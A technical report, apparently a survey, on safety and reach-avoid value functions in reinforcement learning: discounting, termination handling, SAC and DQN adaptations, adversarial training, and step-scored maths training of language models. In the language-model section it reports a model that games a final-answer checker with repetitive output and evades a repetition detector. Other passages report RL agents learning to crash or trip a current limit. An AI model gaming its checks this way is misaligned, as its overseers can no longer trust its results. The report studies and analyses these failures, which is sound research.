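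Hsu and colleagues also compared their objective with an ordinary sum. A simulated particle moved upward at a constant speed and steered left or right to reach a box without touching obstacles. The sum, which was minimized, added −1 for reaching the box and a penalty for hitting an obstacle. With a penalty of 1, training produced a decent policy, but it often passed close to the obstacles. With a penalty of 0.1, training was much slower than with the reach-avoid objective. When two thin obstacles blocked the middle of the course, the policies trained on the sum failed to steer around them, while the reach-avoid policies succeeded from nearly every starting point where success was possible. The sum used γ = 0.95 and the reach-avoid update used 0.9999, so some of the difference may come from their different planning horizons.

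### Updates that keep the sign at any discount

A shorter rule avoids the sign error altogether:

V(s) ← min( g(s), γ max V(s′) )

*TAIL-Safe* (Ahmed and Begum, 2026) uses this form to monitor a robot arm that copies human demonstrations. Its margin measures whether the robot can see, recognise and grasp an object. The paper evaluates a fixed policy, so the policy's own action replaces the maximum. The rule is a contraction for the same reason as before, and applying it repeatedly gives the minimum over t of γᵗg(sₜ). Since γᵗ is positive, it does not change the margin's sign, so the value is negative exactly when there is a failure somewhere ahead. In the first chain at γ = 0.8, the values are −0.128, −0.16 and −0.2, all correctly negative.

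The disadvantage is that all safe trajectories get the same value. If the drone flies safely forever, γᵗg(sₜ) shrinks towards zero, so the minimum is zero. A drone one metre from the zone gets the same value as one 100 metres away, provided that both can stay out. The value no longer measures the safety margin, so all safe actions tie.

Ahmed and Begum did not have this problem because their tasks last about 100 steps and their training targets end at +1 for success or −1 for failure. But with their γ of 0.99, the value at the start of a successful 100-step episode is still at most 0.37. In 200 simulated attempts at picking up a piece of candy, the monitor and its recovery method raised the success rate from 20% to 100%. This is stronger evidence for the whole system than for the update, because recovery worked from only 35% of unsafe starting states until they added a separate loss term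 to make the critic's slopes steeper.

*Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function* (El-Hajj, Solanki and colleagues, 2026) supplies the theory for this type of update. The paper proves that a discounted value control theorists already used is the unique fixed point of a contraction and has exactly the right sign. Time is continuous, so each update also takes the minimum over the moments between two decisions. This detects a drone that clips the corner of a zone and leaves before its next decision.

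El-Hajj and colleagues tested the update on two small systems with known dynamics. One was a double integrator, a point mass whose acceleration the controller sets. It can reach its target from every state, so there was no boundary to check, but the learned values closely matched a numerical solution. The other was a Dubins car, which drives at constant speed and can only steer. It had to avoid a circular region, and the boundary of the learned unsafe set matched a reference computed without discounting well. They leave open whether training with a neural network always converges, since fitting the network after each update can undo the contraction. They also leave reach-avoid problems and random dynamics to future work.

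A companion paper, *Unifying Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability and Reinforcement Learning* (Solanki, El-Hajj and colleagues, 2026), returns to an ordinary sum. It uses a running cost that is zero outside a target set and negative inside it. For a safety problem, the failure region replaces the target set and the agent maximises the total, so the cost becomes a reward that is zero in allowed states and negative in failed ones. The best possible total is zero if the agent can avoid failure and negative if it cannot.

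The usual objection to a sum is that positive rewards can make up for a failure, but this reward is never positive. No penalty needs tuning to get the sign right, and standard reinforcement learning code can train on this reward without a new update. Solanki and colleagues prove that the sign is exact at any discount, that the update is a contraction, and that the discrete-time solutions converge to the continuous-time one as the time step shrinks. Their experiments compare learned values with a numerical solution on the double integrator and do not test larger systems. As with the shorter rule, every safe state has the value zero.

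The table compares the updates at γ = 0.8. The correct values are −0.2 for the first state of the chain and 1 for the endless safe path.

| Update | First state of the chain | Endless path with margin 1 |
|---|---|---|
| min( g, max V′ ) | −0.2 or any lower number | 1 or any lower number |
| (1 − γ)g + γ min( g, max V′ ) | 0.152 | 1 |
| min( g, γ max V′ ) | −0.128 | 0 |
| min( g, 0 ) + γ max V′ | −0.64 | 0 |

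Even a rule that gives the exact sign can warn of failure only a limited number of steps ahead. In the earlier example, a steady margin of 1 ends in a failure of −0.2. With γ = 0.99 and the failure 100 steps away, Fisac and colleagues' update gives 0.56, which has the wrong sign. The shorter rule gives −0.07, which has the right sign, but the critic must be accurate enough to distinguish it from a safe state's value of zero. At 500 steps the shorter rule gives about −0.001, which few networks could distinguish from zero.

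Fisac and colleagues' update therefore suits tasks where the agent needs to know how large its safety margin is, provided that γ ends up high enough to give the required warning time. The other two suit tasks where the agent only needs a yes-or-no answer, provided that the critic is accurate near zero.

### Safe or unsafe, with no discount

Another approach keeps the undiscounted update and deals with its extra solutions directly. Castellano, Min and colleagues (2024), in *Learning safety critics via a non-contractive binary Bellman operator*, replace the margin with a yes-or-no label. If 1 means safe and 0 means unsafe, which reverses their labels, the update is:

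B(s,a) ← ok(s) × max B(s′,a′)

Here ok(s) is 1 in an allowed state and 0 in a failed one. An action is safe if the current state is allowed and some action in the next state is also safe.

Labelling everything unsafe also satisfies this equation, since any number times zero is zero. Castellano and colleagues prove that this is the only useless solution. In every other solution, the agent can remain in the states labelled safe forever without failing, and no path leads into them from the states labelled unsafe. A solution may still label some safe states unsafe. For example, if a building has two safe rooms with no door between them, one solution labels the first room safe and the second unsafe.

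To avoid the useless solution, the method starts with some state-action pairs that the engineer already knows to be safe. It then alternates between three steps:

1. The agent collects episodes, choosing at random among the actions that the network labels safe.
2. The update finds new unsafe examples in the stored transitions.
3. The network trains until it classifies every example correctly, including after the labels have been recomputed.

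Castellano and colleagues tested the binary method on a pendulum that must not fall past the horizontal, using a small grid of points near the upright position as the safe examples. Over five runs, the binary critic failed less often during training than a critic trained with the discounted safety update, and it had a perfect safety rate afterwards. The discounted critic matched that rate only when the agent was restricted to actions with values well above zero, which left it fewer actions to choose from. But the discounted critic used a fixed γ of 0.9999, apparently without the gradual increase that Hsu and colleagues found important, so a better-trained version might have done better. The binary method also needs known safe examples and doesn't measure how far a state is from danger.

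### When the next state is random

All these guarantees assume that an action in a given state always leads to the same next state. If the next state is random, the order of averaging and taking the minimum matters.

Q-learning correctly takes the minimum before averaging over next states, because it computes a target for each next state it observes and then averages the targets. But the next state's value is itself an average over everything that follows, which causes an error one step later.

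With an extra step added to the earlier example, the margins are 1, then 3, then either 3 or −1 with equal probability. Without discounting, the second state's value is the average of 3 and −1, which is 1. The first state's value is then min(1, 1) = 1, although the expected minimum is still 0.

Ahmed and Begum avoid this error by computing each training target backwards through a whole recorded episode, without using the critic's own estimates. Averaging the targets therefore gives the expected minimum, but this can still be positive when some runs fail.

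The shorter rule and the running cost behave differently on endless episodes. Their values are never positive, so a likely good outcome cannot cancel an unlikely bad one, and any unavoidable chance of failure makes the value negative. If every action carries some risk, however, every state has a negative value. The size of the value must then be used to distinguish acceptable risks from unacceptable ones, but it combines the probability of failure with how severe and how distant the failure is.

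Planning for the worst case keeps the sign meaningful. The update then replaces max V(s′) with the best value the agent can guarantee against any disturbance, and remains a contraction. Hsu and colleagues tried this in a game between two simulated cars, in which an attacker had to reach a target before a defender caught it. Their network output a value for every pair of moves.

To check the trained policies, they held the attacker's policy fixed and searched through 59,049 sequences of defensive moves from each sampled starting state. The search overturned the result in 33% of the cases where the attacker had beaten the trained defender, and in 1.2% of the cases where the attacker had lost. The update assumes the strongest possible defender, but the trained defender was often weaker. In one example it chased the attacker, while the search found that blocking the way to the target would have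 worked.

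## Handling final payoffs, episode endings and time limits

The chains of states in the earlier examples ended in an absorbing state, so the last value needed no special rule. But a training episode stops when the drone crashes, lands or runs out of time in the simulator, and the code then has to supply a value for everything that would have come next. The right value depends on the objective and on why the episode stopped.

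### Running rewards and final payoffs

A running reward, such as a charge for fuel, arrives at every step. A final payoff F, such as a score for the landing, arrives once and depends only on how the episode ends. If the code adds F to the last reward, the training targets are:

| Signal | Target during the episode | Target at the last step |
|---|---|---|
| Running reward | r + γV(s′) | r |
| Final payoff | γV(s′) | F |
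| Both | r + γV(s′) | r + F |

Using both a final payoff and a running cost means deciding how much fuel a good landing is worth, which again means guessing a weight. *Solving Minimum-Cost Reach Avoid using Reinforcement Learning* avoids this by making a cost budget part of the terminal condition.

If the final payoff is 1 for success and 0 for failure, the expected payoff without discounting is the probability of success. *Temporal Difference Learning of Probabilistic Reach-Avoid Value Functions* (Fontanari, Crestaz and colleagues, 2026) trains a critic to estimate this probability for a fixed policy. The target is 0 in a failed state, 1 in a goal state and the next state's value everywhere else. Random transitions cause no error here, unlike with a worst-moment critic, because the average of several success probabilities is also a success probability.

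The method assumes that every run eventually reaches the goal or fails. If a robot can stand still forever, the equation no longer has a single solution, as with the hovering drone. Fontanari and colleagues tested the method on systems as complex as a simulated one-legged hopper. They found that when disturbances were random, its sets of safe starting states were less conservative and more accurate than those from worst-case methods.

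An agent that receives only a final payoff has to work out which of its actions led to it. Discounting makes this credit-assignment problem harder. A payoff of 1 is worth 0.37 a hundred steps earlier with γ = 0.99, but only about 0.00003 with γ = 0.9, which is far too small to distinguish from a neural network's errors. Discounting can also change which ending looks best. With γ = 0.99, the agent prefers a mediocre landing worth 0.5 in ten steps to a perfect landing worth 1 in a hundred steps, because their discounted values are 0.45 and 0.37.

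Removing the discount restores the size of the final payoff but does not show which action mattered. If one action in a 100-step episode causes a crash, one-step targets take 100 passes to carry the penalty back to the first step. Training on whole-episode totals reaches every action at once but gives them all the same score, including the 99 that had nothing to do with the crash, so the algorithm needs many episodes to tell them apart.

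### The value after the last step

Standard code sets the next state's value to zero when an episode ends. This is correct for a sum of rewards, because no more rewards will arrive. But for a signed safety value, zero is the boundary between safe and unsafe, so setting the value to zero loses the information about whether the episode ended safely.

Suppose the earlier chain, with safety margins of 1.0, 0.5 and −0.2, ends on entering the third state. With γ = 0.9 and a next value of zero, the second state's target is 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × min(0.5, 0) = 0.05. The target would be the same if the third state were a safe landing. The failure never enters the training data, and the first state also gets a positive value.

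The next value should instead be the final safety margin, g(s′). For a reach-avoid problem it should be the lower of the final target and safety margins, min(l(s′), g(s′)). The target margin alone isn't enough, because a drone can crash inside its landing area. The second chain in the table is the earlier reach-avoid example, which ends safely at the goal.

| Chain, at γ = 0.9 | Next value | First state | Second state |
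|---|---|---|---|
| Safety, ends in failure | 0 | 0.145 | 0.05 |
| Safety, ends in failure | g = −0.2 | −0.017 | −0.13 |
| Reach-avoid, ends at the goal | 0 | −0.145 | −0.05 |
| Reach-avoid, ends at the goal | min(l, g) = 0.4 | 0.179 | 0.31 |

With zero, every sign in the table is wrong.

This mistake is easy to copy from existing code. Hsu and colleagues adapted the double DQN in their published code from the PyTorch tutorial. The tutorial's lines, quoted in the PyTorch forum question *Where does the learning actually happen in the Reinforcement Learning tutorial?*, fill the next-state values with zeros and overwrite only those of episodes that continue. Anyone who starts from the tutorial has to change that step. Hsu and colleagues' paper does not specify a terminal target, but its derivation implies that the target is the lower of the two margins, because that is the value of a reach-avoid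 problem that lasts a single step.

*Agile But Safe* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), which trains a reach-avoid critic for a four-legged robot, does specify the value after the last step. In this report's sign convention, that value is minus infinity. Because minus infinity cannot raise a maximum, the reach-avoid update returns exactly min(l, g) for the last state. For a pure safety value, the equivalent choice is plus infinity, which cannot lower a minimum, so the update returns g.

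The infinity method works only if the final state has its own training record. In many libraries, the last record goes from the second-to-last state to the final one, and putting infinity there would skip the final margin. The code should also use a condition to choose between the two values, because multiplying infinity by an end-of-episode flag gives an undefined result when the flag is zero.

### Termination and truncation

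Simulators usually stop an episode after a set number of steps so that the agent can try other starting points, even though the task has not ended. A drone that is one metre from the no-fly zone and moving too fast to stop has a margin of 1 at the time limit, but its safety value is negative. If the code used this final margin as the next value, the critic would learn that flying toward the zone is safe. In a reach-avoid problem, the same choice would cause the opposite error: a drone a few seconds from its landing area would count as a failure.

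At such a cutoff, the code should use the critic's estimate for the next state, as on any other step. Gymnasium, the most common interface between algorithms and simulators, therefore reports two flags. "Terminated" means the task reached a real end, and "truncated" means something outside the task stopped the episode. Older versions had a single flag, "done", and many programmers treated every ending as real. According to the Farama Foundation's *Gymnasium Terminated Truncated Step API*, only one of the top four Google results for "DQN tutorial" in July 2022 handled the difference correctly.

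The corrected line in the Farama Foundation's *Handling Time Limits* is:

target = r + γ × (1 − terminated) × V(s′)

This is right for a sum. For a safety value, the flag should switch between V(s′) and the final margin. The documentation also gives a robot going out of bounds as an example of truncation, which is unsuitable if leaving the area counts as a failure, as it does at the edges of the screen in Hsu and colleagues' Lunar Lander.

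PPO needs both the termination and truncation flags. Only termination sets the next state's value to zero, but either kind of ending must stop the advantage sum from running on into the next episode, as pseudo-rnd-thoughts explains in *The Value of Autoresetting*. Some simulators reset automatically and return the first state of the new episode, so after a truncation the critic must evaluate the last state of the old episode instead.

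Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017), in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, measured how much the handling of time limits matters. They trained PPO on a simulated hopping robot in episodes of at most a few hundred steps. When PPO used the critic's estimate at the cutoff, the robot learned to hop for at least a million steps, or about two hours. Standard PPO did much worse. In a grid world, the performance of Q-learning with a replay buffer deteriorated quickly as the buffer grew if timeouts counted as real endings. With the correction, buffer size made almost no difference. Larger buffers did harm because the states in which timeouts occur change as the policy improves, which makes old records of timeouts misleading. DQN and SAC are exposed to this problem because they keep records for so long.

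The correction depends on the critic having learned something about what follows the cutoff. If every episode starts far from danger and stops before anything can go wrong, the data contain no failures and the critic has no negative values to propagate to earlier states. Pardo and colleagues recommend varying the starting states. For a safety critic, these should include some that are close to failure.

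### Deadlines that belong to the task

Some time limits are part of the task. For example, a drone may have to reach a meeting point within 60 seconds, and arriving later is worth nothing. The episode then truly ends at the deadline, and the agent needs to know how much time is left.

Pardo and colleagues illustrate this with a driver stuck in a slow queue. Staying in the queue moves the car forward one slot with probability 0.5. Overtaking moves it forward with probability 0.8 but causes a crash with probability 0.1. The driver receives a reward of 1 for reaching the exit in time and nothing otherwise.

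Suppose the exit is one slot away. With one step left, overtaking succeeds with probability 0.8 and waiting with probability 0.5, so the driver should overtake. With two steps left, waiting first gives 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.9 and overtaking first gives 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.88, so the driver should wait, although the car is in the same place. A critic that receives only the car's position has to average these cases, and an actor with the same input can't switch actions based on the time left. In the full problem, which starts nine slots from the exit, PPO learned to adapt to the time left when it received it as an input. Without that input, PPO settled on various poorer strategies.

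On 19 simulated control tasks, adding the remaining time to the observations often improved PPO's results at γ = 0.99. The benefit was larger at γ = 1, where PPO without it often failed badly. Safety critics may have the same problem, because they need a γ close to 1 to get the sign right.

A time input also offers a way to do without the discount. Let V(s, k) be the best worst-moment margin over the next k steps. Then

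V(s, 0) = g(s) and V(s, k) = min( g(s), max V(s′, k − 1) )

When the critic receives the remaining time as an input, each value depends only on values with less time left. An estimate that is too low therefore cannot perpetuate itself through a loop of states, and the update no longer has to be a contraction. But the critic must learn a separate value for every amount of remaining time, and its values exclude everything after the deadline. Pardo and colleagues' hopping robot, trained with a time input, learned to throw itself forward just before the episode ended because the fall came too late to affect its return. A drone trained the same way could head for the no-fly zone in the last second of an episode.

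He and colleagues give the remaining time to the policy that runs the robot but not to the reach-avoid critic. If the episode ends while the robot is still on its way, the critic therefore gets a failure target for a position where the robot would have succeeded with more time. Such cases should be rare, because the robot earns its full position rewards only if it arrives before the last second or two.

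The table gives the next value for each kind of ending. The values in the last column are correct only if the critic also receives the remaining time.

| Objective | Failure or arrival | Training cutoff | Real deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of rewards | 0 | Critic's estimate | 0 |
| Safety value | g(s′) | Critic's estimate | g(s′) |
| Reach-avoid value | min( l(s′), g(s′) ) | Critic's estimate | min( l(s′), g(s′) ) |
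| Probability of success | 0 or 1 | Critic's estimate | 1 if at the goal, otherwise 0 |

### Ending the episode at failure

Many engineers end an episode as soon as the agent fails and rely on this to teach safety. Ending early saves simulation time and protects real hardware. When the objective is a sum of rewards, it also acts as a penalty, because the agent loses all the reward it could still have collected. If a walking robot receives a reward of 1 per step and γ = 0.99, it loses up to 100 in discounted reward when it falls.

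The size and even the sign of this penalty depend on the rewards. Suppose a drone receives a reward of −1 per step for energy use and needs 50 steps to reach its goal, where the episode ends. With γ = 0.99, the discounted return for the trip is −39.5. The return for crashing on the first step is −1, so the drone learns to crash. To prevent this, the crash penalty has to exceed 38.5, or 62.4 if the goal is 100 steps away. It has to be at least 99 to work at every distance.

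If the rewards are positive instead, the drone avoids the goal as well as the crash. At 1 per step, crashing at once is worth 1, completing the trip is worth 39.5, and circling forever is worth 100.

Kobayashi (2023), in *Intentionally-underestimated Value Function at Terminal State*, tested how shifting the rewards affects learning on a simulated double pendulum that the agent must balance. With the original, positive rewards, code based on PPO had a mean score of 5,501 and code based on SAC had 8,662. After Kobayashi subtracted 10 from every reward, making them all negative, the agents learned to fall over, and both scored about 36, equivalent to roughly four steps of good balancing.

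The same thing happened on hardware when Kobayashi trained a robot with five motorised joints, hung from a bar, to swing in a coordinated way. Its rewards were always negative, and the episode ended if a motor drew too much current. When the value after the ending was set to zero, the robot learned to trip the current limit as fast as possible. Kobayashi's remedy keeps the critic's estimate at the end of the episode but subtracts a correction, which is larger when the values were still changing. Of the three methods tested, only this one learned the task. On the pendulum with negative rewards, it scored 6,020 with PPO and 8,132 with SAC. However, it can slow learning when the episode ends in success, because it lowers the estimated value of every ending.

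A worst-moment objective gives the agent no reason to fail early, as long as the next value is the final margin. Stopping at the first contact creates another difficulty because the margin is then only slightly negative. In the earlier example with a steady margin of 1, a failure margin of −0.2 gave 18 steps of warning. With a failure margin of −0.01, the value is still slightly positive one step before failure. Recording a fixed margin of −1 for any failure solves this by extending the warning to 68 steps, without changing which states are truly safe.

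He and colleagues set the margin to 1 in ordinary states and −1 at a collision. After each collision, they relabel the last ten steps so that the margin falls evenly from 0.8 to −1. Without this relabelling, the critic's values did not reflect the danger of hitting the sides of obstacles.

### Scoring an answer or its steps

Language-model training involves the same choice between running and final scores. When a model solves a mathematics problem, the written solution is the episode. A program can check the final answer and give a reward of 1 or 0, or a process reward model can score every step. *Stop Summation*, by Cheng and colleagues, on the collapse of summed step scores, compares and combines these signals.

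Suppose a five-step solution has an error in its third step and ends in a wrong answer. The table shows the credit each step receives without discounting.

| Step | Step score | Final answer only | Sum of scores | Minimum score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 0 | 1.6 | −0.6 |
| 2 | 0.7 | 0 | 0.8 | −0.6 |
| 3 | −0.6 | 0 | 0.1 | −0.6 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.7 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |

The sum gives the most credit to the opening steps of a failed solution, and this credit grows with the number of steps. The minimum penalizes every step up to the error and gives later steps zero, because they can't change the lowest score. Cheng and colleagues get this effect by reweighting only the step scores, so the rest of the training code stays the same. Training then compares each solution with seven others to the same problem, so the zeros in the final-answer column become negative if any of the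 others are correct.

They trained three models on about 8,000 problems. The combined version used step scores for all the problems and checked the final answer for a tenth of them. These are the average scores on five mathematics benchmarks:

| Starting model | Before training | Final answer | Minimum step score | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.6 | 43.8 | 45.6 | 47.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 39.5 | 48.3 | 49.3 | 53.3 |
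| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 33.5 | 40.6 | 40.3 | 43.3 |

Training with step scores took about 30% as many training steps as training with final-answer scores to reach the same accuracy on one of the benchmarks, but did not lead to a clearly better model. The faster training fits the credit-assignment problem, since only step scores identify the error.

Combining step scores with final answers gave the best results for all three models, but the largest gain is less solid than it looks. The combination beat final answers alone by five points on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, and 4.5 of those points come from a single benchmark with only 40 problems. The scores are also from each run's best checkpoint, so they don't show any later collapse. Checking a tenth of the final answers did keep training from collapsing, whereas step scores alone eventually led to the empty replies described earlier.

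Solutions also have a time limit, here 8,192 tokens (the word fragments in which the models write). A solution that reaches the limit without an answer earns nothing from the answer check, so the limit acts as a real deadline. The model can in principle track elapsed time by how much it has written, and Pardo and colleagues consider elapsed time sufficient when the limit is fixed.

A final-answer check can also reward bad behaviour along the way. When Cheng and colleagues doubled the weight of the step scores in the combined version, Qwen2.5-7B began to produce long, repetitive solutions that the checker marked as correct, and training collapsed within five updates. Scoring these solutions as wrong did not help much, because the model learned to repeat itself in ways the repetition detector missed.

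## Adapting DQN and SAC

Working DQN or SAC code needs only a few changes to learn a safety value, and the same procedure works for both:

1. Compute the safety margin of each state, and the target margin if there is a goal. Store them with the state, action, next state and termination flag.
2. Replace the additive target with a safety or reach-avoid target.
3. Keep the replay buffer, the target network and the squared-error loss.
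4. Start with a low γ and raise it in stages.

A margin depends only on the state, so a stored record stays valid even when the policy changes. The buffer stores margins rather than computed targets, so each increase in γ applies to old records as well as new ones.

### The two targets side by side

In the table, a* is the action that has the highest value under the live DQN network in the next state, and a′ is a fresh sample from the SAC actor. Q⁻ is a target network, and g and l are the margins of the state in which the agent acted.

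| Objective | Double DQN | SAC |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | r + γQ⁻(s′,a*) | r + γ( min(Q₁⁻(s′,a′), Q₂⁻(s′,a′)) − α log π(a′) ) |
| Safety | (1 − γ)g + γ min( g, Q⁻(s′,a*) ) | (1 − γ)g + γ min( g, Q₁⁻(s′,a′), Q₂⁻(s′,a′) ) |
| Reach-avoid | (1 − γ)min(l, g) + γ min( g, max( l, Q⁻(s′,a*) ) ) | (1 − γ)min(l, g) + γ min( g, max( l, min(Q₁⁻(s′,a′), Q₂⁻(s′,a′)) ) ) |

If the next state really ends the episode, its final margin replaces the Q⁻ terms. SAC's actor loss keeps its form because it already pushes the actor towards actions with high critic values.

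Some methods store a different margin. *ISAACS* (Hsu, Nguyen and Fisac, 2023) trains a SAC-style controller against an adversary and uses the margin of the next state, s′. Without the adversary, its target is (1 − γ)g(s′) + γ min( g(s′), Q⁻(s′,a′) ).

Suppose a drone has a margin of 1 and can choose between two actions, which lead to states with safety values of 3 and 1.5. With the table's target, both actions score 1, because the current margin is the lowest. With the ISAACS target, they score 3 and 1.5. The tied safety value is correct, but it gives a SAC actor no gradient. Only the entropy bonus shapes the policy there, so the actor learns to choose at random between the tied actions. The ISAACS version is therefore better for training a controller. However, its Q(s,a) leaves out the current state's margin, so a drone that is already inside the no-fly zone can get a positive score for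 flying out.

For double DQN, Hsu and colleagues found that the discount factor, the buffer size and the network architecture mattered most. Their buffers held 10,000 transitions for simpler problems and 50,000 for harder ones. They reduced exploration on the same schedule as they raised γ. Over the first 30% of training, the share of random actions fell from 95% to 5% and γ rose to about 0.997. The agent explored most while the targets were still close to the immediate margins. A small buffer soon loses the failures from this early period, and a competent policy produces few new ones, which is a reason to keep adding risky starting states.

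### A summed cost against a reach-avoid value

The earlier particle experiment by Hsu and colleagues directly tests what the new target changes in DQN by comparing a summed cost at γ = 0.95 with a reach-avoid value at γ = 0.9999. The summed cost counts every step, so the particle receives −1 for each step in the target box and the penalty for each step in an obstacle or outside the area.

Each version had 50 training runs of 400,000 updates. The researchers tested each run from 1,281 starting positions and compared its success rate with the highest rate the geometry allows. Reach-avoid training ended with a higher success rate than training on the sum, even when the sum used a penalty of 1, the better of the two penalties tested.

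The smaller penalty, 0.1, did worse partly because an episode ended only when the particle hit the outer boundary. A particle could cross an obstacle, incur the penalty and still collect the reward for reaching the target. Three steps inside an obstacle reduce the return by less than 0.3, while one step in the target ten steps later adds 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.6. Crossing is therefore the right choice under the summed objective, although it counts as a failure.

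On the course with two thin obstacles, the researchers tried two termination rules for the sum. When episodes ended only at the outer boundary, the learned policy succeeded only from positions near the target. When episodes also ended at a collision, the policy did better, especially at the sides, but still failed from the central region below the obstacles.

The second termination rule removes the incentive to cross an obstacle. With a penalty of 1 or less, any safe arrival has a negative total cost and any collision before arrival has a positive one. The objective therefore ranks the outcomes correctly, so the remaining failures come from learning. Hsu and colleagues suggest that the value changes so abruptly at the top of the obstacles that the target's reward hardly spreads to the region below. The low discount factor may also have contributed, because at γ = 0.95 a reward 60 steps away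 is discounted to about 5% of its value.

The policies trained with a summed cost passed closer to obstacles because that cost is the same whether they narrowly miss an obstacle or stay far from it. The reach-avoid score instead depends on the smallest distance to an obstacle along the trajectory.

### Choosing a route by its best reward

The same one-line change can make Q-learning maximise the largest reward instead of the total. *Maximum Reward Formulation In Reinforcement Learning* calls this version Max-Q and uses the target max( r, γ max Q(s′,a′) ). It compares Max-Q with ordinary Q-learning on a grid of 3 rows and 12 columns. The agent starts in the bottom left corner and has 11 moves. Some cells hold gold, which the agent can collect once. An empty cell gives a reward of −1, and most cells in the middle row give −8.

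If the agent follows the bottom row, it collects nine rewards between 2.1 and 2.9 and then a 6. If it follows the top row, it collects mostly smaller rewards but ends with 7.2 and 9.

| Route | Total reward | Best reward | Algorithm that chose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bottom row | 27.5 | 6 | Q-learning |
| Top row | 26.8 | 9 | Max-Q |

Each algorithm chose the same route in all ten runs. Movement in the grid is deterministic, so the results are free of the averaging error that can distort this update.

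Early in training, Max-Q collected less total reward because it often moved up through the middle row despite the penalty of 8. The penalty does not affect the maximum, so every 11-move route to the 9 has the same best reward, including routes that cross one of the penalized cells. An engineer who wants the agent to avoid these cells needs a reach-avoid target, which also limits how bad the worst moment can be.

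### Which of the twin critics to trust

SAC uses the lower of its two critics' estimates, which is also the cautious choice for a safety margin. For example, if an action's true safety value is −0.1 and the critics estimate 0.05 and −0.15, SAC uses −0.15 and correctly treats the action as unsafe.

When two critics give different estimates, the code should use the one that is worse for the agent. For critics that predict cost or the probability of failure, this is the higher estimate. If the true failure probability is 0.2 and the estimates are 0.05 and 0.25, using the lower one makes failure look a quarter as likely as it is. The code should also use the higher estimate for a safety value from a paper in which negative numbers mean safe.

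In *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Based Safe Reinforcement Learning for Emergency Collision Avoidance*, Jiang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) train a SAC agent to steer a car around obstacles on slippery roads. The agent uses the lower of two reward critics' estimates but has only one cost critic.

Jiang and colleagues guard against optimism in a separate safety value, learned from recorded driving, that is low when the car is safe. Taking the minimum over all possible steering actions could select an action that never occurs in the recordings and whose estimated value is too low. They therefore train a second network to approximate the lowest value among the recorded actions, using a loss that weights low values more heavily than high ones.

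Using the lower of two estimates can make the critic underestimate safety, and this error grows with γ. Suppose the lower estimate is on average 0.02 below the true value, and a drone hovers safely with a margin of 1. With γ = 0.9, the safety target settles at 0.82. With γ = 0.99, it settles at −0.98, so the critic labels a safe state unsafe. The underestimates accumulate because each update passes them on, and the minimum with g limits only overestimates.

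Clipping the targets at the lowest possible margin stops the values from falling indefinitely, but it would not correct the sign in this example. If the region the critic labels safe shrinks each time γ rises, this bias is one of the first things to check.

### Keeping entropy out of the safety value

SAC's entropy bonus causes a similar problem. In the target for a safety value, it can move the boundary between safe and unsafe.

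In the earlier three-state safety chain, which ends in certain failure, γ is 0.9. If the entropy bonus is 0.05 per step (for example, with α = 0.1 and an entropy of 0.5), adding it to the next state's value raises the second state's value from −0.13 to −0.085 and the first state's from −0.017 to 0.069. The critic then labels the first state safe, even though it leads to certain failure, because the bonus rewards the actor's randomness.

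The entropy bonus can also be negative, because a sufficiently narrow continuous distribution has negative entropy. A bonus of −0.02 per step has the same effect on the hovering drone as the twin-critic bias of 0.02. At γ = 0.99, the critic would classify the drone as unsafe because the actor's action distribution is narrow.

Hsu, Nguyen and Fisac avoid both errors by leaving entropy out of the critic's target. They include it only in the policy losses, where it encourages exploration, and gradually reduce its weight during training. *Latent Safety Filtering for Humanoid Locomotion Using Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (2026) also uses entropy in the policy loss but not in the critic's target, for a walking robot. Adapting standard SAC code therefore means deleting the entropy term from the critic's target but keeping the one in the actor's loss.

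A temperature α that works for summed rewards can also be too large for safety values. With γ = 0.99, an ordinary SAC critic can output values up to 100 times as large as a single reward. A safety value never exceeds the largest margin, and one action often changes it only slightly, so the entropy term can outweigh clearance in the actor's objective.

Even without the bonus, the target samples a′ from the actor, so the critic evaluates a policy that sometimes makes random mistakes. These mistakes usually lower the value near danger. But sampling also makes the future random, even in a deterministic simulator, so the critic's averages can stay positive when a small fraction of runs fail. Both effects shrink as α falls and the actor settles on one action.

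### Training against an adversary

A controller that is safe in a simulator may fail on a real robot because of wind, slippery ground or errors in the model. ISAACS (Iterative Soft Adversarial Actor-Critic for Safety) prepares the controller for the worst disturbance within a stated limit by training a second policy to choose disturbances that make the controller fail.

The two policies share one critic, Q(s,a,d), where d is the disturbance. The controller tries to raise this value and the disturbance policy tries to lower it. The critic's target is

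y = (1 − γ)g(s′) + γ min( g(s′), Q⁻(s′,a′,d′) )

where a′ and d′ are fresh samples from the two current policies. Hsu, Nguyen and Fisac describe a single critic, without SAC's usual twin. A second critic would create a dilemma here, because the lower estimate is cautious for the controller but optimistic for its opponent.

Training proceeds as follows:

1. Train the controller with SAC and no disturbance. Then hold it fixed and train a disturbance policy to attack it.
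2. At the start of each episode, choose a starting state and draw an opponent from a leaderboard of past disturbance policies, with a higher probability for those that win more often.
3. Run the episode. At each step, store the state, both actions, the next state and the next state's safety margin.
4. Update the critic and the disturbance policy at every gradient step, but update the controller only once every several steps.
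5. From time to time, add the current controller and disturbance policy to their leaderboards. Play every new pairing, rank the policies by win rate and drop the worst if a leaderboard is full.

The slower updates in step 4 give the disturbance policy time to find the current controller's weaknesses. This matches the definition of robust safety, in which the disturbance can respond to the controller's choice. The leaderboard keeps the controller from specialising against one opponent and forgetting how to handle earlier ones. Both features address a problem in the earlier two-car game, where a learned defender was often too weak to show whether the attacker was safe.

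The test problem was a small simulated car on a straight road with five obstacles. The car's state had five dimensions (two for position, plus speed, heading and steering angle), few enough for a grid method to compute a near-exact solution. The safety margin was the smallest of three numbers based on the car's heading, its distance from the road's edge and its distance from the obstacles. Episodes lasted 200 steps, or 20 seconds.

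Hsu, Nguyen and Fisac compared ISAACS with SAC trained without disturbances and with SAC trained on random disturbances (domain randomisation). Over 400 starting states and three training seeds, both SAC controllers became much less safe as the allowed disturbance grew. The ISAACS controller trained against the strongest disturbances came close to the grid solution. Random disturbances are poor preparation because pushes in different directions partly cancel out, whereas an adversary can keep pushing the same way.

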